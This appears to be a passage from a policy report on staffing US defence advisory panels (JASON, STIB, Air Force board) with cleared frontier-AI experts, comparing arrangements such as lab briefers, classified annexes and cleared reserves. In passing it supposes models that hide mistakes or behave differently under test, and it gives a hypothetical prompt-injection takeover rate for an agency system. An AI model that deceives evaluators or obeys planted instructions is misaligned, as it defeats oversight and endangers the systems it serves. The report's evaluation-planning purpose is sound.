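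Biologists joined in the 1990s. The group ran training sessions to help physicists and biologists understand each other, and taught physicists to sequence DNA. It later studied how to counter microbes that an enemy had genetically engineered, and whether the Navy's sonar exercises were causing whales to strand themselves. Joyce, the biochemist, became head in 2011.

So JASON can build expertise in a new field when its sponsors keep asking about it, and can bring people from that field into its leadership. Training sessions could work for AI too. In a few weeks, a physicist could learn to examine the internals of an open-weight model, and would then be better able to question a specialist's claims.

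The biologists were easier to recruit than frontier AI researchers would be, though. Many of the best biologists worked at universities, as JASON's physicists did, so JASON could recruit them in the same way and offer them the same summer session. That would also work for AI professors, but to recruit people at the labs, JASON would have to change where it looks and perhaps when it meets. The closest precedent, its refusal of DARPA's two executives, is discouraging.

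### How the Pentagon fills STIB

The Pentagon could put AI researchers on its own Science, Technology, and Innovation Board (STIB) much faster. The secretary or deputy secretary approves each member for one to four years, subject to annual renewal. Under the board's charter, members can serve two terms in a row, or more with special approval. STIB's *Board-Membership* lists technical credentials and pre-eminence in a field as the criteria. When the Department of War announced a second round of appointments, it said it had selected people for their "disruptive mindset" and their commitment to the American warfighter. A lab researcher could meet all of these conditions, but they are broad enough that the secretary could choose almost anyone.

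Annual renewal also gives the Pentagon an easy way to drop a member whose advice it dislikes. A sponsor can't drop an individual JASON member, although it can stop paying for studies.

The second round brought STIB to 33 of a possible 40 members, so the Pentagon could appoint seven AI specialists without removing anyone. It could also create an AI subcommittee, normally of up to 15 people, who need not belong to the full board. They would have to meet the same requirements as full members, so a subcommittee would add seats but wouldn't make anyone easier to appoint. A subcommittee may report only to the board, which has to deliberate on its findings before they reach the Pentagon. If the specialists concluded that a model was unsafe, they would have to convince a board on which hardly anyone could check their reasoning.

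### Who the 33 members are

Official biographies describe 17 of the members, and The Newport Buzz's *Angus Davis appointed to Science and Technology Innovation Board* describes one more, a technology entrepreneur. The table below groups these 18 roughly by main background, though several would fit in more than one row.

| Main background | Members | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Physics and nuclear engineering | Anastasio, Galambos, Javorsek, Nikolich, Trebes | 5 |
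| Other engineering | Betz, Jette, Tousley, Walker, Wysocki | 5 |
| Computing, AI software and cyber operations | Butler, Coleman, Gosler | 3 |
| Biotechnology | Jackson | 1 |
| Business, management and intelligence operations | Bierbauer, Davis, Jacobson, Mooney | 4 |

Five of them have worked on AI in some form, according to the Science, Technology and Innovation Board's *Gary Butler*, *Victoria Coleman*, *Dan Javorsek*, *Bryant Wysocki* and *Milan (Mitch) Nikolich* (all 2026). Butler patented a way to improve neural networks that classify signals, and his company sells AI software for air and missile defence. Coleman, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a former director of DARPA, once ran a start-up that applied AI to sustainable development. Javorsek led DARPA programmes on AI for air combat. Wysocki worked on neuromorphic computing, which uses hardware modelled on the brain. Nikolich,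 the chair, used to oversee the Pentagon's research on AI, lasers, microchips and several other fields.

None of this is research on frontier models. Defense One's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* mentions private-sector experts in advanced neural networks on the board, probably referring to Butler. But a network that classifies radar signals does one narrow job. Its testers can compare its answers with known ones, and they don't have to worry that it will detect a test and behave differently. Javorsek's background may be more useful, because he also commanded the unit that ran operational tests of the F-35 and other combat aircraft. He would know how a system that passed its trials can fail in service, though he might not know how to look for hidden behaviour in a language model.

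Many of the members have had very long careers, and at least five of the 18 were working by about 1984. The Science, Technology and Innovation Board's *John Betz*, *James Gosler*, *Brad Tousley*, *James Trebes* and *Michael Anastasio* (all 2026) give some of the dates. Betz, a specialist in satellite navigation, started work in 1976, Gosler has more than fifty years' experience, and Nikolich began at the outset of Ronald Reagan's missile-defence programme. Anastasio, the only person to have directed both the Los Alamos and Livermore nuclear laboratories, retired in 2011, a year before deep learning took off.

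That experience suits the board's work on the Kwajalein missile test site, but perhaps not its other early task, improving the Pentagon's software delivery. The Science, Technology and Innovation Board also lists generative AI among its recent study topics, so the Pentagon does ask its advisers about AI.

The remaining biographies, all from the Science, Technology and Innovation Board, are *Steven Walker*, *Jim Galambos*, *Alicia Jackson*, *Thomas Mooney*, *Bruce Jette*, *Alec Bierbauer* and *Alexander Jacobson* (all 2026). Most of these people also come from defence or intelligence. Walker, another former director of DARPA, was later Lockheed Martin's chief technology officer. Jette ran the army's acquisitions, and Bierbauer was a CIA case officer. Galambos is still in government as chief architect of Golden Dome, the administration's missile-defence programme. Of all 18 people, six have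 worked at DARPA and only Coleman works mainly as a professor.

Jacobson, an investor who co-founded the venture capital firm 137 Ventures, has the clearest link to a frontier lab. Jacobson previously led another firm's research into investing in SpaceX, which now owns xAI.

The other 15 members are harder to classify, because the Department of War's list gives only names, titles, ranks and degrees. The well-known ones include David Norquist, deputy defence secretary in the first Trump administration; Christopher Miller, acting defence secretary at the end of that administration; Kelvin Droegemeier, a meteorologist who ran the White House science office; and Shaun Maguire, a venture capitalist. None of the 15 seems to be known for frontier AI research, though full biographies would be stronger evidence.

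The second round of appointments also added fewer scientists than the first. The department lists doctorates for 12 of the 18 people in the first round and 3 of the 15 in the second. It may have left out some degrees, but the difference is large. If the Pentagon was trying to fill gaps in technical expertise, it doesn't seem to have considered frontier AI one of them.

A former senior defence official told Defense One that the board should look at "all aspects of AI". The official also complained that its members at the time of the first round were all white and mostly men, which would damage the board's credibility with the public.

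### The Air Force's board

The Air Force secretary nominates members of the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board, and the defence secretary approves them. In July 2026 the Department of the Air Force announced 14 appointments, including the chair and vice chair. Betz led 52 people when he chaired the board from 2008 to 2011, so 14 appointments would fill more than a quarter of a board that size. JASON would need about three to seven years to recruit that many people.

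*DAF Names 14 Scientific Advisory Board Members* (Smith, 2026) lists some of the appointees' employers as a group, including Iowa State University, Sandia National Laboratories, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the defence company RTX. Several members previously held senior posts at organisations such as Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and NASA. Robert Behler, one of the best-known appointees, used to head the Pentagon's operational testing office.

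Smith names no frontier lab among the employers, and none of the 14 seems to be known for research on frontier models. One or two could have relevant experience that a list of employers doesn't show. For example, Lincoln Laboratory and Sandia both do AI research, although neither develops frontier models.

The Pentagon doesn't appear to avoid people with commercial interests. Butler sells software to the military, and Mooney works for Parsons, an engineering contractor. The Pentagon had also made a former head of research at OpenAI an army reserve officer in 2025. Officials more likely chose people they already knew, for questions they were used to asking. The dispute with Anthropic may have discouraged them from looking for candidates in the labs, but it can't explain the lack of AI professors.

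### Candidates B and D

Candidate B, the tenured professor with no lab ties, is much like the people JASON has recruited for decades. B can't apply, so JASON's leaders would have to notice B's work, which is more likely if B knows a member or once attended a programme that prepares young professors for defence advice. B would also need to enjoy problems outside AI, because members work on whatever the sponsors ask about. B's chances would be much better if an agency had just asked for a study of model evaluations and JASON had nobody to lead it.

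STIB would be a less natural place for B. Most of the members whose careers are public have spent years in the armed forces, the Pentagon or the defence industry, and Coleman, the one professor, had already led DARPA. She was born in Greece, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Atlas AI*, so the Pentagon will appoint someone born abroad. B has no shares to sell and could fill one of the seven vacant seats, but a senior official would have to decide that the board needed an AI specialist and then think of B.

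Candidate D, who recently left a lab, would probably find JASON harder to enter. In 2011 Finkbeiner described its members as mostly academics, so the rule against non-academics may not be absolute. But JASON admits people for scientific brilliance, and D's best work may be unpublished, which would leave JASON little to judge it by. If D became a professor, JASON could assess D's work more easily and D would have summers free, but D would also start losing touch with the newest models.

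Many STIB members came from companies, so D's career would look less unusual there. The obstacles would be D's vested shares and the need for the defence secretary's approval, which D would be less likely to get if the lab was Anthropic. D might be the only member who had worked on a frontier model. D could then spot mistakes the others would miss, but they would have no way of telling when D was wrong.

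## Arrangements for using experts who cannot be full members

Lab employees, foreign nationals and people still waiting for a clearance can all help a cleared panel without joining it. The quickest arrangement, which an agency could set up within weeks, is for the panel to question them and write the advice itself. Slower arrangements bring experts closer to the classified work, but none avoids all five tests.

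### Lab staff as briefers

The FDA's advisory committees regularly hear from people who cannot be voting members. A drug company's scientists present their trial results, the agency's reviewers present a separate analysis of the same data, and the members question both before they vote. JASON also opens its studies with briefings from sponsors and outside specialists.

An AI panel could do the same. Suppose an agency wants to know whether a vendor's model would hide its mistakes on a classified network. The panel could meet the vendor's researchers in an ordinary conference room and ask which tests the model had failed and how they had changed its training in response. The members would then work out what the answers meant for the agency's system. The researchers would need neither a clearance nor US citizenship to brief the panel. Section 208 wouldn't apply to them, because they would speak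 for the vendor and not for the government, and the vendor could decide what they disclosed.

Briefers can come back as often as the panel likes. In 2005 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that an outsider who takes part in a committee's meetings counts as a member only if they have a vote or a veto over its decisions.

An uncleared briefer can't be told the classified part of a question, so the answer may not fit the agency's plans. For example, if the panel asks a researcher how often instructions hidden in a document can take over a model, the researcher may give the rate for web pages when the agency plans to use the model on intercepted messages in several languages. If the vendor has cleared engineers, the panel should ask for them.

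The more common worry is that briefers will steer the panel. A company chooses whom to send and what they show, and members who have never trained a model may not notice what is missing. In a closed session of the commission investigating the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, a NASA manager similarly gave an incomplete account of the night before the launch. Allan McDonald, who worked for the company that made the booster rockets, stood up and told the commissioners that the company's engineers had recommended against launching in the cold.

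The commission was lucky that McDonald was in the room. A panel can depend less on luck by naming the people it wants to hear, including junior engineers and former employees, asking for documents as well as talks, and putting the same questions to a rival lab. With briefers, a panel probably needs only one or two members with lab experience, but it needs at least one, because somebody on the panel has to recognise an evasive answer.

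### An unclassified study with a classified annex

Uncleared experts can also do research for the panel. They study an unclassified version of the problem and write a report. Cleared members then add an annex that applies its findings to the real system.

Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear stockpile, divided their work in a similar way. The government's specialists knew which questions about nuclear weapons were dangerous but couldn't tell the company all the reasons, so they wrote a list of warning signs that they could share with its technical staff. Anthropic used the list to build a filter for conversations with its models and tested the filter on several hundred artificial conversations. In August 2025 it reported that the filter had caught about 95% of the harmful conversations and raised no false alarms.

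That worked because the specialists could reduce what they knew to a list. It is harder when the answer depends on how an agency has set up its system. In an invented example, uncleared researchers find that instructions hidden in a document take over a certain model 2 times in 1,000. The people writing the annex know that the agency's system reads 50,000 documents a day and that an adversary could probably plant 100 of them each day. They can therefore expect a takeover about once every five days, an estimate neither group could have made alone. They also know whether the model can send messages or only write summaries, which determines how much a takeover matters.

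The results of an unclassified study may also not apply to the real system. The researchers might have tested the model on tidy English text, and its error rate on real intercepts might be ten times higher. The best protection is for the people writing the annex to rerun a sample of the tests on the real system and report the difference. One or two cleared members should also help design the unclassified study so that it resembles the real system as closely as secrecy allows.

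The uncleared researchers would never learn that their rate was wrong, and might go on citing it. Some will dislike putting their names to half a report. The sponsor should agree with them in advance on what they may publish, because officials could decide afterwards that the study revealed too much about the question that prompted it.

This arrangement would suit Candidate C, the Canadian, who could do most of the technical work without an LAA. It would also suit Candidate A, except that A's shares in a lab would still give A a financial interest in the result.

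### People who have just left a lab

Someone who has recently left a lab, such as Candidate D, can join a panel as a full member after selling any lab shares and, for some subjects, waiting out a cooling-off period, a fixed time during which a newcomer stays away from matters involving a former employer. Advisers already face a one-year cooling-off period in most cases. Presidents from Obama to Biden made their full-time political appointees pledge to observe a two-year period, and President Trump revoked the latest version of that pledge in January 2025.

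If D left in October 2026, a two-year waiting period would end in October 2028, and D would then be judging models whose training D had never seen. If an agency made D wait longer than the law requires, it would lose much of its reason for recruiting D.

The panel could use D before the waiting period ends. The wait covers only D's former employer, so D could start with a rival's model. When current lab staff brief the panel, D can also question them to get the recent facts D lacks.

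Selling holdings and waiting don't help an expert get selected, as the case of Collin Burns suggests. In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Burns, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then replaced him during onboarding. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reports that an official said the department had decided to go in a different direction. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had realised only after Burns's selection that he used to work for Anthropic.

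The department's statement doesn't contradict the Post's account, which is plausible because the Pentagon had declared Claude a supply-chain risk the month before. Burns was going to lead an office, a more prominent job than a seat on a panel. Even so, someone leaving Anthropic might prefer to approach JASON, where no political appointee approves members.

### Government testers and exchange appointments

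Government staff who test frontier models aren't paid by the labs, and some can see models before the public does. MediaPost's *Google, Microsoft, xAI To Send Models To U.S. Government For Security Review* reported that the three companies agreed in May to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access to new models. According to a summary by IAPS, a think tank, the June executive order set up a voluntary scheme under which the government can use the most capable models for up to 30 days before developers share them with other trusted partners. The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to all models but didn't say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

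Testers who spend thirty days with a model can learn a lot about what it does but much less about why, because they may not know what data and rewards the lab used in training. Their expertise therefore complements a former lab employee's but doesn't replace it.

The civilian centre, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is also poorly placed to lend experts. It has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and no permanent director, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). At METR's top salary, that budget would pay for about 20 people and leave nothing for computing.

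Independence is also a problem. ABC News reports that, according to two former officials, the White House recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this could lead the centre to soften its findings, though others think it might bring it more money. A panel could avoid much of the problem by having government testers present their own analysis and leave the vote to outsiders, as the FDA does with its reviewers.

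The national laboratories have more people with clearances. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia employ thousands of scientists who are cleared to see nuclear weapons data, and in January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer that all three use. Laboratory staff know how a commercial model behaves in classified work, which hardly any professors do. But they haven't trained a frontier model, and because the laboratories depend on the Department of Energy for their budgets, they may hesitate to criticise its projects.

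An agency can also borrow experts under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets a university lend a professor to the federal government for up to two years, with a possible extension of two more. DARPA has long recruited many of its programme managers this way. Some nonprofits and federally funded research centres can lend staff too, but companies can't. The federal conflict-of-interest statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, applies to the borrowed person, who also needs the same clearance as anyone else in the job.

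The Pentagon has a separate exchange programme that lets company employees work at the department for three months to two years while their company keeps paying them. The law bars them from seeing trade secrets that would be valuable to their employer. A lab engineer on this programme could help test the Pentagon's own tools but couldn't examine a rival's model, so the exchange would be of little use to a panel comparing vendors.

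Nonprofits have started to arrange placements as well. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* announces a fellowship that will quickly move experienced technical and policy people into federal offices to ease what it calls an urgent shortage of expertise. The Federation of American Scientists' *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) reports 3,700 applicants for a fellowship in AI safety policy. But those fellows develop public proposals, so the number is weak evidence of how many applicants would accept a background investigation and lifelong review of their writing.

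### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in early June, tells defence and intelligence agencies to adopt commercial AI faster. It replaces a Biden administration memorandum and includes several orders that affect the supply of cleared experts.

Agencies must use special hiring and pay powers to recruit technical AI staff. Within 120 days, the Office of Personnel Management had to "initiate efforts" to set up an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of people from outside government to help with AI problems as needed. In the same period, the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA had to form partnerships with willing companies to protect their most advanced technology. The partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence, joint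 exercises in attacking AI systems, and help vetting personnel.

Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, a law firm's summary, stresses that these partnerships are voluntary. The memorandum lists vetting help only as something a partnership may include, so the government doesn't have to offer it to any particular company either.

The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to switch off a system the armed forces depend on. Agency heads can make exceptions of up to a year, including for testing and evaluation. This could matter to a panel that wants to question a vendor's researchers after a dispute between the vendor and the Pentagon.

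The 120 days ended in early October. By early December, nobody appeared to have reported a company receiving help with vetting, although agencies and labs might well keep such help quiet. The reserve's deadline was easy to meet, since officials could "initiate efforts" without enrolling anyone.

The labs have a reason to want help. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) describes an alleged attempt to make secret recordings at OpenAI. Researchers said the case showed that labs should control employees' access to sensitive information more tightly.

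### Why vetting for a lab job is not a clearance

Just Security proposes that labs vet people according to the harm they could do. For most employees, a lab would check only their immigration status and whether they appear on government watch lists. Those who query unreleased models or test whether the models can help with weapons would face questions about their travel, business ties and contacts abroad. The few who could copy a model's weights or disable its safeguards would go through something like a clearance investigation, with a detailed questionnaire, continuous checks and criteria adapted from the government's 13 guidelines.

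A lab can't easily do all of this vetting alone. In California, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone must disclose what the inquiry covers, get written permission and let the person ask for a copy of the report. A witness told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because a candidate shouldn't see a counterintelligence assessment. If the government did the sensitive checks, it could keep the information and send the lab only a recommendation.

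An employee who passed even the deepest of these checks would have no security clearance, because the lab would be deciding who may handle its models and only the government can decide who may see government secrets. The two processes also have different aims. Just Security proposes vetting largely so that foreign staff can keep their jobs, whereas a clearance is for citizens. Agencies normally accept a clearance from another agency when its holder moves, but none has to accept a lab's decision.

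Lab vetting could still help a future adviser a little. Candidate A would already have gathered the addresses, travel dates and foreign contacts that the clearance form requires, and would know early which of them might cause trouble. But a lab might accept weekly calls to parents in China that an administrative judge would not. And if officials advised the lab against A based on information A couldn't see, the same information might count against A in a later clearance application.

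### Clearing a reserve before a study needs it

An agency could avoid the long wait by clearing experts before it has a study for them. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton leads a task force that has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). A new adviser's Top Secret clearance takes 243 days on average, so anyone who applied when the task force began would probably get one about four months after it finished. The task force can instead use briefers or people who already have clearances.

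The government has kept a reserve of outsiders before. Starting in the 1950s, its National Defense Executive Reserve trained company executives to fill federal posts in an emergency. JASON is also a kind of reserve, since its members keep their clearances between studies.

The rules discourage clearing people just in case. The executive order that limits clearances to citizens also requires a "demonstrated, foreseeable need" for access, and contractor rules forbid companies from building up a stock of cleared employees. MITRE therefore couldn't clear 40 AI researchers in the hope that a sponsor would want them. An agency could create a real need by giving each reservist a small classified task every year, such as reviewing the government's tests of new models. This would also help reservists keep up to date.

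A reserve would have to be much larger than a panel. Suppose that 60% of the people an agency approached received a clearance, that half of those had no conflict on a given question, and that 40% of the people without a conflict could spare the time that summer. Only 12% would be available, so the agency would have to approach about 42 people to get five on average. If each person's availability is independent of the others', it would still get fewer than five about four times in ten.

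These percentages are guesses, but they show that the labs alone can't fill a reserve. The earlier estimate was that 26 to 42 of the technical safety staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta are citizens, and nearly all of them would have conflicts. The reserve would need professors, nonprofit staff, and people like D who leave the labs and could start the clearance process while selling their shares.

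The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) promises that the new reserve will consist of "top non-governmental experts" but doesn't say whether they will have clearances. The agency in charge has been slow to recruit. Its Tech Force, which brings technologists into government, took on 10 people in its first six months, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The Pentagon then started its own branch of the programme, called War Force (Graham, *Pentagon launches 'War Force' initiative to onboard tech talent*, 2026). Reservists keep their outside jobs, which should make them easier to recruit than full-time staff but makes conflicts of interest more likely.

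### The Defense Science Study Group

Candidate B, the professor with no lab ties, mostly needs an introduction to defense work. The Defense Science Study Group has offered this to young science and engineering professors since the mid-1980s. DARPA pays for it, and the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research centre, runs it. A class of fewer than 20 professors spends about 20 days a year for two years visiting bases, laboratories and headquarters, hearing classified briefings and writing short studies. Several former members have gone on to join JASON or the Pentagon's boards.

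B would finish the programme with a clearance, some knowledge of how the armed forces work, and acquaintances who could recommend B to JASON. The programme does nothing about citizenship and doesn't teach anyone how frontier models are trained. It is also slow, because classes have usually started only every two years. A professor who missed the 2026 class might begin in 2028 and finish at the end of 2029. If each class included three AI researchers, the programme would produce 15 in ten years.

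DARPA could run a shorter version for AI, perhaps replacing some of the base visits with a month at a government testing centre. Professors would then learn about both current models and secret systems in the same programme. Nobody appears to have proposed this, and the testing centre would need more staff to teach them.

### Allied governments' experts

The UK's AI Security Institute, which is much larger than its American counterpart, worked with it in late 2024 to test new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

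A British clearance doesn't count as an American one, but the United States can release classified information to the British government, which then vouches for the people it sends. The NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, have long posted staff to each other on this basis. A British expert could therefore join a classified discussion of how to test models for hacking skills, for example, if American officials had approved the material for release to Britain. The expert would have to leave when the panel discussed anything marked for Americans only, which might include weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems.

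This could also be the quickest way to get classified advice from Candidate C. Canada set up an AI safety institute in 2024. If C took a job there and received a Canadian clearance, Canada could send C to brief the panel without anyone having to show that no American was available. However, C would be speaking for the Canadian government and might need its approval before criticizing an American vendor.

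Allied experts can have ties to American labs too. Matt Clifford, who chaired ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, took a job at Anthropic in 2026. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) reports that the safeguards meant to let him do both lasted five days before he gave up the chair, and that members of Parliament asked how anyone had approved the conflict. An American agency that accepted an ally's expert would be relying on that ally's ethics checks, so it should ask about shares and job offers itself.

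One advantage of using an ally's expert is that, unlike a STIB member, they don't depend on the US defence secretary for reappointment, though their own government might still tell them to phrase their advice tactfully.

### The arrangements compared

In the table, "yes" means that an arrangement largely removes the obstacle for the people it uses, and "no" means that they face it in full.

| Arrangement | Current expertise | Citizenship | Clearance | Conflicts | Selection |
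|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab staff brief, members write | Yes, if the lab is open | Yes | Yes | Partly: briefers may steer | Yes |
| Unclassified study, classified annex | Yes, but not of the real system | Yes, except for the annex | Yes, except for the annex | No | Partly |
| Recent leavers | Yes, for a year or so | No | No | Yes, after selling and waiting | No |
| Government and national laboratory staff | Partly: they test models but don't train them | Yes: cleared staff are already citizens | Yes, for most secret work | Partly: they depend on the government | Partly |
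| Exchange appointments | Partly: best for academics | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Reserve cleared in advance | Partly: needs refreshing | No | Yes, for those who pass | No | Partly |
| Defense Science Study Group | No | No | Yes, but slowly | Partly: professors may have lab ties | Partly: helps with JASON |
| Allied governments' experts | Yes | Partly: only releasable material | Partly: only releasable material | Partly: the ally does the checks | Partly: the ally chooses |
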